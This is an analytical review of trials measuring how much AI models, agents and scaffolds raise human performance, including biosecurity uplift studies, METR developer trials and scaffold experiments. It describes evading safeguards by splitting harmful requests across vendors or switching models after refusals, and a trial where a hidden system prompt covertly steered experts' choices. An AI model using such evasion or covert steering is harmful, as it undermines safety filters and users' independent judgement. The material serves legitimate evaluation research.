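There are two reasons to doubt that code execution would have helped. First, a model that misunderstood how the fragments join would have written the same mistake into its program, and the wrong answer would have looked more trustworthy because it came from code. Second, the participants' chat products may already have been able to run code. If the models did run code on this step and still chose badly, a lack of tools was not the problem. The transcripts might settle this if they record when a model ran a program. A more direct test would give the participants' original questions to the same mid-2025 models with and without code execution.

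Newer models alone have not solved cloning design in general. *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) tests whether models can write complete cloning plans. The strongest model in the comparison, GPT-6 Astra, passed 27% of the tasks that required a full protocol. Given ten attempts at each task, it still solved only 36 of the 50 (72%) at least once. The model usually failed because it skipped a check that an experienced molecular biologist would make routinely, and seldom because it lacked knowledge.

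The gap between 27% and 72% is roughly what a perfect checker could gain by choosing the best of ten attempts, though a real checker would make mistakes. A scaffold can check plans and choose between them, so it may be able to improve performance considerably without a better model. This too is an inference, since *BenchBench-Cloning* leaves to further work whether self-checking and selection improve the results.

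These results are compatible with what Rodriguez and colleagues found. The trial's participants chose from a bank of ready-made fragments, and Hong and colleagues describe their cloning task as simpler than real cloning. A model can choose fragments well and still fail to design a whole procedure. *LABBench2* (2026), a benchmark of biology research tasks, made a similar move from narrow to complete problems by replacing its predecessor's questions about cloning scenarios with tasks that require the whole design. Active Site had selected its vendors partly for their models' scores on cloning questions, but cloning was the only one of the five tasks in which the AI arm did worse than the internet arm.

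### Biology tasks that need no laboratory

The uplift looks much larger when the task is to answer a question. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four task sets that the experts had attempted.

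The trial had two groups. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the long design and coding tasks, and each person stayed in one condition throughout. The main result therefore depends heavily on a small number of people. Some participants had also evaluated language models or written prompts for them, so they were novices in biology but not necessarily in AI.

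People in the AI condition used a tool that connected them to many models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. They also had more than a plain chat assistant, because they could use Gemini Deep Research, a browsing agent that searches the web and writes a detailed report by itself. But Zhang and colleagues limited it to one request an hour and advised participants to use it judiciously. Because everyone in the AI condition had the agent alongside the other models, the overall result doesn't isolate its effect.

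The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. For the written tasks, Zhang and colleagues tested the models alone by giving them each question in a single prompt with no worked examples. A novice who had pasted every question into the best model and copied its answers should have matched that model's score on average. The participants must have lost accuracy, perhaps by choosing a weaker model, asking about only part of the problem or overruling a correct answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that users were not getting the best help the models could give.

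In the virology design challenge, human participants had an advantage over the models because they received a key scientific paper, while the models had to find the relevant literature themselves. The paper may also have narrowed the gap between the two human conditions, because participants in both started with the most useful document.

Zhang and colleagues justified offering many models partly on the grounds that a misuser could break a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces and spread them across several companies' products. *Novice Uplift?*, a commentary on the trial, objects that they did not track whether participants did anything like this or switched models after a refusal. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the range of models contributed to the uplift or whether one good model would have done as well.

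Safety filters also differed between trials. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' trial faced the products' normal safeguards, yet 89.6% reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. Filters seem to have mattered more in an earlier RAND trial of attack planning, where participants using public versions of the models ran into refusals. RAND randomly assigned 15 teams to use either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and found no significant difference in how viable their plans were (P = 0.64), according to Gupta and colleagues. The models dated from the summer of 2023, so weak models and strict filters could each have contributed to this result.

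Models of about the same age quadrupled accuracy in Zhang and colleagues' trial but barely changed completion in the Active Site trial. A correct answer finished the task in Zhang and colleagues' trial, while Active Site participants still had to carry out the remaining steps by hand in the laboratory. That difference can't be the whole explanation, because choosing DNA fragments is the part of the Active Site trial most like Zhang and colleagues' tasks, and nearly half of the participants who got that far used the wrong fragments. Active Site participants also had to notice that they had a sequence problem, gather the right information and turn it into a usable question, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave their participants the question.

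### Ratios from Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's own trials in 2025 tested planning and written protocols. Zhang and colleagues report that its trials with novices showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire a biological weapon, and that this contributed to the stricter safety level the company gave Claude Opus 4. They add that earlier trials of this kind tended to be very small, with perhaps 8 to 10 participants, and to test one model at a time. In a March 2025 account of its testing, Anthropic said that even the highest-scoring plan contained critical mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

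Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that people with the model scored 1.97 times as high on a virus reconstruction task as people with only the internet. The participants held PhDs, so this figure doesn't measure uplift for novices. In a 2026 trial with 33 PhD-level biologists, Anthropic reported average scores of 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without it, a ratio of about 1.7.

These ratios are not directly comparable with the 1.42 from Active Site or the 4.16 from Zhang and colleagues, because they are ratios of different things. Anthropic's compare graders' scores for written work, Active Site's compares success rates in a laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues' compares correct answers. A ratio also depends heavily on how well people do without AI. If novices answered 4% of questions correctly without AI, for example, a ratio of 4.16 would take them to about 17%, a gain of about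 13 percentage points. In the Active Site trial, AI access raised success at growing cells from 55% to 69%, a slightly larger gain of about 14 points, but a ratio of only 1.25. A regulator who read only the ratios would think the first effect far bigger. But a rise from 4% to 17% would roughly quadruple the number of people who get an answer right, and for a dangerous task that may matter more than the gain in points.

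### When the interface gets in the way

A small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States shows how a setup that seems to offer more can be worse. For *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They randomly assigned five to use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five to use the internet alone. The three-day task involved getting bacteria to produce a harmless protein.

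While designing the study, the researchers had volunteers try a version of ChatGPT that could talk, listen and take in video. They expected untrained people to follow spoken and visual instructions more easily than text, but the volunteers generally found the interface distracting and read text instead. The model also gave poor directions for laboratory equipment, repeatedly telling people to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

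For the pilot itself, the researchers switched to o1 with text prompts and encouraged participants to use its "deep research" mode, in which the model works through many sources before it answers. The earlier problems seemed to go away, but the researchers had changed the model, the interface and the research tool all at once, so nobody can say which change helped. A new problem was that o1's answers were often so long that participants lost time looking for the part they needed.

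Three of the five people with AI completed the task on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of the AI group about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the AI group's total rose to four. The researchers give the other group's total as three, but the successes they report for its two attempts add up to two.

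Participants who got stuck were also offered help from a specialist, who could help them write another prompt. Romero-Severson and colleagues wanted each person to get through as much of the procedure as possible, which makes sense in a pilot meant mainly to learn how to run such studies. But a novice working alone would not have a specialist to help. The help probably raised success in both groups and may have hidden some of the difference between them.

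### No trial with an agent arm

As of early December 2026, no public biology trial has assigned novices to separate arms, one with an agent that can run code and handle files and one with a chat assistant. The deep research tools in the trials by Zhang and colleagues and by Romero-Severson and colleagues come closest, since they search and read by themselves, but both trials included them as part of a single AI condition.

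The groups in the large planning study by Gupta and colleagues differed in whether and when people got the model, not in what the model could do, so the study does not fill the gap. Outside biology, RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* covers a trial that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges with AI tools and half without AI, so the main comparison is also between access and no access.

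Cost may be part of the reason. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The essay argues that most of this is fixed, and that giving participants another model is straightforward once they are in place. Adding an agent would probably take more work than adding another chat model, because the team would have to decide what the agent may open, run and change, and keep those permissions the same for every participant.

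Adding an agent arm would probably change results most on tasks that people do entirely on a computer. Zhang and colleagues' participants lost accuracy somewhere between the question and the submitted answer, and an agent that did the whole task might avoid some of that loss. In the Active Site trial, an agent might have chosen the right DNA fragments for participants, but 17 of the 29 who already had a workable plan for the cloning task did not complete it.

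## Trials of people working with coding and research agents

Nobody has randomly assigned biology novices to either an agent or a chat assistant, but researchers have made a similar comparison with programmers. *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?*, an issue of a research newsletter, covers a study by Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI, which makes the agent OpenHands. The researchers recruited 20 people who were experienced with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built into code editors, but new to agents. Each person solved realistic tasks with both products, in random order. They completed 60% of tasks correctly with OpenHands and 25% with Copilot (P = 0.02), and those who succeeded spent about half as much of their own time when using OpenHands as when using Copilot. Some data analysis problems required a program to collect information from web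 pages, and nobody solved those with Copilot.

Since each person used both products, differences in skill between people can't explain the gap. But OpenHands and Copilot differ in several ways, including the loop, the tools and the interface, so the 35 points can't be attributed to any one of them. Judging by the web problems, permission to run code and reach the internet may explain much of the gap, but this is a guess. One of the two organisations also had a commercial interest in the result.

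Other trials have randomised whether people get access to AI, which model they get, or what instructions the agent receives. Nearly all the participants are skilled professionals.

### METR's trials with software developers

METR ran its first developer trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and for each task METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The result applies to tools that developers have since replaced.

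*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) reports on a repeat trial that METR started in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks from 143 code repositories. The typical developer had ten years of experience. As before, developers described each task in advance, METR assigned it to "AI allowed" or "AI disallowed", and the developers recorded how long it took.

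| Developers | Change in task time when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A negative number means that tasks took less time. Both later estimates are negative, but their intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much faster.

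METR randomised only whether developers were allowed to use AI. Developers could choose their tools, and during 2025 more of them took up agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The tools used under "AI allowed" therefore varied between developers, and probably between August and December for the same developer. Because the estimates average over this variation, they can't show whether agents helped more than chat assistants did, or why returning developers seem to have gained more than new ones. The new developers also worked on smaller and less mature projects, which could also explain this difference.

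### Developers who would not work without AI

Random assignment still gives a fair estimate of the effect of a mixture of tools, although that estimate is hard to interpret. METR's larger problem was that the people and tasks in the trial were no longer typical. More and more developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but take AI only 2.

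Holding back a few such tasks can greatly change the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight of them take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 hours with AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 80, or by a third. If the developer keeps the last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers measure a drop from 80 hours to 76, or 5%. These figures are invented, but a trial could find a result like −4% in the same way, even if its participants save far more than that in their ordinary work.

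Developers were also less likely to finish a task if METR had told them to do it without AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. If developers mostly abandoned the tasks that would have taken longest without AI, the finished ones would make work without AI look faster than it was.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away some developers who would have accepted the restriction for more money, but it considers higher expectations of AI the main cause. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. It expects the problem to get worse as models improve, because the people who gain the most from AI have the most reason to avoid a trial that might take it away. In principle, the measured speed-up could fall even as agents get better.

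Developers using agents also found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent was running, and some ran several agents at once. Suppose a developer spends 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, the agent runs for 50 minutes in between, and the same task takes 50 minutes by hand. The task appears to take 20% longer with AI if the developer records the full hour, but only a fifth as long if they record just the 10 minutes.

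Developers also told METR that they attempted different kinds of tasks with agents, and that the quality of the finished work sometimes differed, for example in how many tests they wrote. Comparing only hours doesn't account for either change.

Estimates that don't come from trials tend to be higher, but they have their own problems. In an entry in METR's *Notas de investigación*, a list of its research notes in translation, Thomas Kwa starts from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI. He argues that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone more than double what an individual researcher there can do. He may be right, but his conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions, since people with agents may write a lot of code they would not have thought worth writing by hand.

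### Four hundred social scientists with a coding agent

As an alternative, METR considered assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI, so that nobody could hold back their best tasks for the AI condition. METR worried that even more people would refuse to take part and that the trial would have less power to detect an effect.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that randomised people's access to a coding agent. It avoided refusals by recruiting researchers who had not yet adopted coding agents, and so had nothing to give up, and by not forbidding the control group anything. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Gave 400 Scientists Claude Code*, recruitment began in March 2026 and produced 1,208 qualified quantitative social scientists in the United States and Canada. Anthropic separately followed the 248 who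 already used coding agents. It randomly selected 400 of the others to receive two months of Claude Code and surveyed everyone over six months.

The researchers who got Claude Code started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They did not submit or post more papers, and Faisal adds that their work scored no better on quality. Six months is a short time to finish a social science paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. They may also have been easy to start but not worth finishing.

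The randomised comparison doesn't support the claim that agents make social scientists more productive or improve their work, at least within six months. Yet researchers who had adopted agents on their own produced more research than those who hadn't, and an automated grader rated their work higher. The two results may differ because productive researchers adopt new tools sooner, or because learning to use an agent well takes longer than two months of access.

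The treatment in this trial combined a model, a scaffold, a set of tools and a free subscription, which participants used on their own projects. Columbia University hosts what appears to be the trial's consent form, which offered people either Claude Code or additional gift cards and instructed anyone who used the AI tools to follow their institution's AI policy. If some universities restrict what researchers may give to an AI system, two participants with the same subscription could have had agents with access to very different data.

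Many people in the control group used AI as well:

| Task | Used AI, offered Claude Code | Used AI, control group |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning | 34% | 25% |
| Analysis | 42% | 35% |
| Robustness checks | 39% | 28% |

The offer raised AI use by only 7 to 11 percentage points on these tasks. On each task, most people who received the agent did not report using AI, while at least a quarter of the control group did. Coding agents were also spreading among social scientists in general, with regular use among those Anthropic surveyed rising from 20% in March to 40% in October.

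Dividing the average effect by the change in AI use probably overstates the effect on people who changed their behaviour. If the offer brought AI to only one person in ten, and the other nine gained nothing, a 14% average increase would mean that the tenth person started 140% more projects, which is hard to believe. More likely, the offer also led some people who already used a chat assistant to switch to an agent, which a question about using AI at all would not detect. To estimate the effect of the agent itself, researchers would need to know which kind of AI each person used, in both groups. The 14% is still a good estimate of a narrower effect, that of a company giving this product to researchers who have not tried one like it.

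### Assigning the model and fixing the task

METR's next design, used in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), addressed several of these problems. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud gave every participant the same task, which was to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a trained model further training) run as fast as possible. They randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each participant eight hours of active human time.

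People working with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the average performance that people working with Opus 4.6 reached after eight hours. METR reports this as a 1.8-fold speed-up, which is the ratio of the two times (8/4.4).

A small difference in results can produce a large ratio of times. People optimising a program often find the big savings early and only small ones later. If progress with Opus 4.6 had nearly stopped by the fifth hour, even a slightly better program from the Fable 5 group would produce a large ratio. The ratio would also change if the researchers used six hours as the reference point instead of eight. The 1.8 ratio therefore describes this task over this period, and doesn't mean that all research would go 1.8 times as fast.

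The design has clear advantages over the developer trials. Participants can't hold back tasks, because there is only one, and they have little reason to refuse to take part, because everyone gets a capable AI. Counting only active human time removes most of the confusion about what to record while an agent runs.

However, active time doesn't measure total time or computing costs. An agent that works alone for three hours between messages adds very little active time, so a model that runs longer without help can look faster even if the job takes longer from start to finish and costs more to run. Active time is probably the right measure of how much researchers can get done, but it may not be the right one for a misuser with a deadline or a small budget.

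The pilot compares two models with each other, so it can estimate how much more one adds than the other. If c₁ and c₂ are configurations that differ only in the model, then U(c₁) − U(c₂) = E[Y(c₁)] − E[Y(c₂)], because the average without AI appears in both uplifts and cancels. The comparison can't estimate the size of either uplift. Two models might differ by a factor of 1.8 whether both are far better than working by hand or the weaker one is no help at all.

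The difference between models also depends on the rest of the configuration. For example, a newer model may gain more than an older one from permission to run long experiments, and the gap between them would then shrink if neither had it. This would be an interaction effect, in which the benefit of one part depends on another. Randomising only the model measures its effect in the setup the researchers chose, and that effect could be larger or smaller with a different scaffold.

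A good agent might also do nearly as well without people on a task like this one, because it can time the program after every change and keep whatever makes it faster. The AI-only condition that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend would show whether the 1.8 mostly reflects a difference between the agents.

METR presents the work as a test of the method. It published the result as a research note, a format it uses for unpolished updates that get less review than its full reports. The numerical result should carry less weight than the design, which keeps the task fixed and randomizes one part of the configuration.

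### A coin flip in the system prompt

*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial at Anthropic by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, to analyse a dataset with a coding agent and recommend a policy. Participants could not see what they had been assigned. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), they spent about an hour with Claude Code, running the model Claude Opus 4.8, in a browser-based code editor. They had to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then say whether the cooperative should expand the programme or end it.

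*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions in the analysis, each with two defensible options. One was whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield per unit of operating cost. Another was whether to compare farms by adjusting for their differences or by looking at how each group had changed over time. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. A hidden system prompt told the agent to make an honest case for that option, not to falsify any data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

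Participants chose the agent's option on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% that chance alone would produce. If the agent's lean settled a share s of the decisions and had no influence on the rest, participants would still match the agent on half of the rest by chance. Total agreement would then be s + (1 − s)/2, which equals 0.86 when s = 0.72. This matches the main estimate that Herdagdelen and colleagues report, which is that an agent that leaned towards an option made participants 72 percentage points more likely to choose it than an agent that leaned the other way.

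The lean also affected participants who had already taken a side, raising the rate at which they abandoned it by 53 percentage points.

The result for the final recommendation is less clear. The agent's lean on that question moved people by 17 points, which could be chance (P = 0.069). But the four earlier leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The coin flips seem to have shaped the analysis, which then shaped the advice. The team did not plan the comparison behind the 82% in advance, so it calls for more caution than the 86%.

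Few participants showed any sign of having noticed the agent's influence. They correctly recalled most of what they had decided, and over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Interviews alone would have missed most of the agent's influence.

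Reading this as a failure of judgement can fairly be questioned, because both options were defensible every time and a participant who went along with the agent lost nothing. In a one-hour exercise about an imaginary cooperative, arguing with the agent takes effort and has no obvious benefit. KIberblick also notes that the team registered its analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, though with an effect this large, the delay is unlikely to have mattered much to the main result.

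The trial is a well-designed experiment on configurations. Everyone had the same model, tools, data and screen, and a few lines in the system prompt that no participant saw changed most of the decisions. The trial did not measure uplift, since it had no group without an agent and no right answer to score against. Still, a report that lists the model and tools but leaves out the system prompt can omit a major influence on the results.

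This influence would be harder to notice in an ordinary uplift trial, because every participant would get the same system prompt. Here, the coin flips varied the direction of the leans, so they could be compared. If a trial's agent always prefers one way of designing an experiment, nearly everyone in the AI arm will use that design, and their scores will rise or fall together depending on how good it is. Recruiting more people would not help, because even a trial with 500 participants would only measure how people do with that one system prompt.

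The same is true of model preferences that don't come from a prompt. In an early report on its survey of social scientists, Anthropic warned that an AI system's "distinctive analytical choices" could affect what researchers collectively believe. Two models with equal benchmark scores may favour different methods, so replacing one with the other could change what participants do, even if it doesn't change how well they could do the work.

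### What each trial assigned

| Trial | What chance decided | What stayed open | What the result estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, late 2025 | Whether a developer could use AI on a task | Which tools, how many agents, which tasks to submit | The effect of allowing AI on tasks that people would accept doing by hand |
| Anthropic, social scientists | Who received Claude Code for two months | Projects, data, other AI tools in both groups | The effect of offering one product to people new to such products |
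| METR, fixed task | Which of two models a participant used | How the participant directed the model | How much faster one model makes people on one task |
| Herdagdelen and colleagues | Which options the agent favoured | Whether the participant went along | The effect of hidden instructions on people's choices |

Trials lower in the table provide more evidence about causes but are less like ordinary work. None randomly assigned both the model and the tools, so none can show whether a better model makes a particular tool more or less valuable to its user.

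Herdagdelen and colleagues varied five leans at once, and 50 people were enough because every participant contributed to the estimate for every decision. A trial could vary browsing and code execution in the same way, randomizing each separately. It would probably need more people, because few tool settings are likely to change results by 72 points.

### How much carries over to novices

The effect sizes in METR's trials probably don't apply to novices, because the developers in those trials could do every task by hand and AI could only save them time. For novices, it is often more useful to measure whether they finish at all.

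The 20 Copilot users are the closest to novices in these trials, because they had not used agents before. They still did much better with the agent, which suggests that people can benefit from one without months of practice. But they knew how to program, so they could recognise a sensible result and describe a problem precisely. Many of the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial had trouble doing this.

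If people who analyse cause and effect for a living go along with an agent's preferences, novices may well do so too, because they have less expertise with which to question them. This would help novices when the agent is right and hurt them when it is wrong. Some models in the Active Site trial recommended the wrong DNA fragments. An honest agent might correct such an error if it is able and permitted to test its own plan. The agent in the leaning trial was told to correct itself when the data clearly contradicted it.

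Records of ordinary use suggest that skilled users still succeed more often with coding agents. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, partly to find out whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent through complex work. Around 15% of novice-level sessions ended in a success confirmed by the records, compared with 28% to 33% at higher skill levels. Among sessions that ran into difficulty, 4% of novice-level sessions and 15% of expert-level sessions ended in confirmed success. The study did not assign tasks, so novices may have attempted different ones from more skilled users.

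Novices also gave up more often. About 19% of their sessions ended with no code written, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. If many novices stop before the agent has done anything, an intention-to-treat analysis could show little uplift among them even when the agent can do the whole task.

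## Experiments that change the scaffold and keep the model

Trials with people usually test the model, scaffold and tools together, partly because participants are expensive. Running agents without people costs far less, so researchers can test one model in several scaffolds on the same tasks. These experiments measure how the agent performs alone rather than human uplift, but they show how much the scaffold can change results. The published effects range from less than one percentage point to nearly fifty.

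### Crossing models with scaffolds

Suppose one company's model scores 70% in its own scaffold and a rival's model scores 60% in a different one. Either the models or the scaffolds could explain the ten-point difference. A crossed design separates their effects by running every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Researchers also repeat each combination, because an agent can succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next.

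*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) tested five models in each of five scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex. The models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the team could host them all in the same way. The 107 tasks involved doing clinical calculations, finding a fact in a long patient history, working through clinical data, and completing administrative jobs in a web browser. The team ran every combination of model, scaffold and task three times, for a total of 8,025 attempts, each with a one-hour limit. The scaffolds ran more or less as their developers released them, so their prompts, retry rules and stopping rules all varied together.

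For each type of task, Wang and colleagues split the average score of model m in scaffold h on run r into five terms:

y(m,h,r) = μ + α(m) + β(h) + γ(m,h) + ε(m,h,r).

Here μ is the average of all the scores. The model effect α(m) is how far model m's average lies above or below μ, and β(h) is the same for scaffold h. The interaction γ(m,h) is what remains of the average for model m with scaffold h after subtracting μ, α(m) and β(h). It is large when a scaffold suits one model better than another. The term ε(m,h,r) is how far the score of run r is from the average for its combination of model and scaffold.

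Squaring each of the last four terms and summing the squares across all the runs gives that term's contribution to the variation. When every combination has the same number of runs, the four sums add up to the total variation around μ, so dividing each sum by the total gives that term's share.

Four of the averages from the patient-history tasks make a small example:

| Share of questions answered correctly | Codex | Claude Code | Model average |
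|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Scaffold average | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.80 |

Qwen averages 0.06 above the overall mean of 0.80 and GPT-OSS 0.06 below it, while Claude Code averages 0.03 above the mean and Codex 0.03 below it. Without an interaction between model and scaffold, Qwen in Codex would score 0.80 + 0.06 − 0.03 = 0.83. It scored 0.86, so the interaction is 0.03, and it has the same size in the other three cells. Moving from Codex to Claude Code raises GPT-OSS's score by 0.12 and leaves Qwen's unchanged. The squared effects are 0.0036 for the model, 0.0009 for the scaffold and 0.0009 for the interaction, so the model accounts for two thirds of the variation between these four averages, and the scaffold and the interaction for a sixth each.

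This calculation leaves out noise. Each average covers three runs, whose standard deviations range from 0.03 to 0.10. If these are ordinary sample standard deviations, noise makes up about 42% of the variation between single runs, the model's share falls to 38%, and the other two shares fall to about 10% each. Noise also affects the averages. With three runs per cell, chance alone would produce a squared scaffold effect of about 0.0005, more than half of the 0.0009 in the example. The grid illustrates the arithmetic but is too small to show how much scaffolds matter.

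Averaged over the four types of task in the full experiment, the model accounts for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12% and run-to-run noise for 18%. The shares depend heavily on the task. For patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model together account for 40%. For the clinical data tasks, where agents rarely succeed, noise accounts for 40% and the model for 36%.

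No scaffold was best for every model and type of task. The leading scaffold beat the runner-up by more than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks in only two of the 20 combinations of model and task type. In both, the leading scaffold was Claude Code and the model was GPT-OSS.

### Gaps of 34 points and more

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. On some benchmarks, it compares a specialised scaffold with a generalist one that used the same general-purpose tools and prompts on every benchmark. On one set of 50 real software problems, the specialised scaffold, SWE-Agent, did better than the generalist in 11 of 12 comparisons.

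The 34-point gap that people often cite from this project comes from its live leaderboard page for the 50 problems, *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, which lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 68% and again at 34%. The gap is not in the project's paper, whose results predate that model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) identifies the scaffolds as SWE-Agent for the higher score and the generalist for the lower.

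Each figure comes from a single run, one with 34 solved problems and the other with 17. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, since its standard error would be only about nine points even if the two runs had used different problems. But the better run cost about twice as much per solved problem, at about $15 ($506 in total) compared with $7.50 ($128 in total).

Other gaps on the same page are larger. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 48 points lower with one scaffold than with the other, and o3 scored 46% with one and zero with the other. The o3 run that solved nothing cost $586, more than the run that solved 23 problems. This result probably reflects a fault in how the model and scaffold worked together, not just a scaffold with fewer useful features. Such faults seem common. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that agents had hit an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing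 file in roughly 40% of failed tasks.

The evidence from tau-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, is much weaker. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) ran three models in each of the benchmark's four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved one model's average score by as much as 0.267, on a scale from 0 to 1. But each combination of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, once each, so 0.267 is a difference of four tasks. The team found no statistically significant differences and treats the numbers as rough estimates. As the largest of 18 possible comparisons, the 0.267 figure is also prone to overstate the true difference, a bias known as the winner's curse.

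One of the four tau-bench scaffolds shows the model a few worked examples before it starts. Kapoor and colleagues found that the version in the benchmark's official repository included real benchmark tasks among those examples, and they discarded their own results for that scaffold. If Zhang, Motaali and colleagues used the same examples, some of the tau-bench swing could come from leaked answers.

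Zhang, Xu and colleagues make the strongest case that scaffolds matter more than models. They took three models with similar scores on a coding leaderboard and built three increasingly sophisticated scaffolds. The minimal scaffold could not compress a long conversation, retry a failed action or check the work. The full scaffold could do all three, and could also return to an earlier state if the agent went wrong. Each combination of model and scaffold attempted 100 software problems twice.

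| Problems solved (%) | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. The decomposition above attributes 87.5% of the variation in these nine averages to the scaffold, 9.5% to the interaction between scaffold and model, and 3% to the model.

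### A scaffold effect of 0.3%

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports almost the opposite result. It tested three newer open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks, counting one attempt per task. One scaffold, mini-swe-agent, gives the model a single command-line tool and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add separate tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no 30-second limit.

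| Tasks solved (%) | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

The gaps come from unrounded scores. Dan and colleagues attribute 31.7% of the variance in success to the task, 2.65% to the model, 0.29% to the scaffold and 0.36% to the interaction. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run within a task.

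The scaffold had a larger effect on cost than on accuracy. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, although it solved slightly more tasks in mini-swe-agent. GLM-5.3, however, used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three scaffolds. Wang and colleagues cite a separate experiment, on command-line coding, that also found large differences in cost but small ones in accuracy. They also cite one on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, where accuracy differed by up to 28 points between scaffolds.

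Even in this careful experiment, some failures had little to do with how well the agent programmed. Pi and OpenCode placed a different version of the program Node on the agent's path than the grading software used. In 13 attempts, the agent rebuilt a component with that version and the grader then crashed. The team counted all 13 as failures.

### Different tasks, similar averages

A model can solve different tasks in two scaffolds even when its average scores are nearly the same. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, GLM-5.3 solved 620 of 642 tasks in Pi and 619 in OpenCode, including 12 that it solved only in Pi and 11 that it solved only in OpenCode. It solved 631 tasks in at least one of the two. Some of the gain over a single scaffold is luck, since a second attempt in the same scaffold would also have solved a few new tasks.

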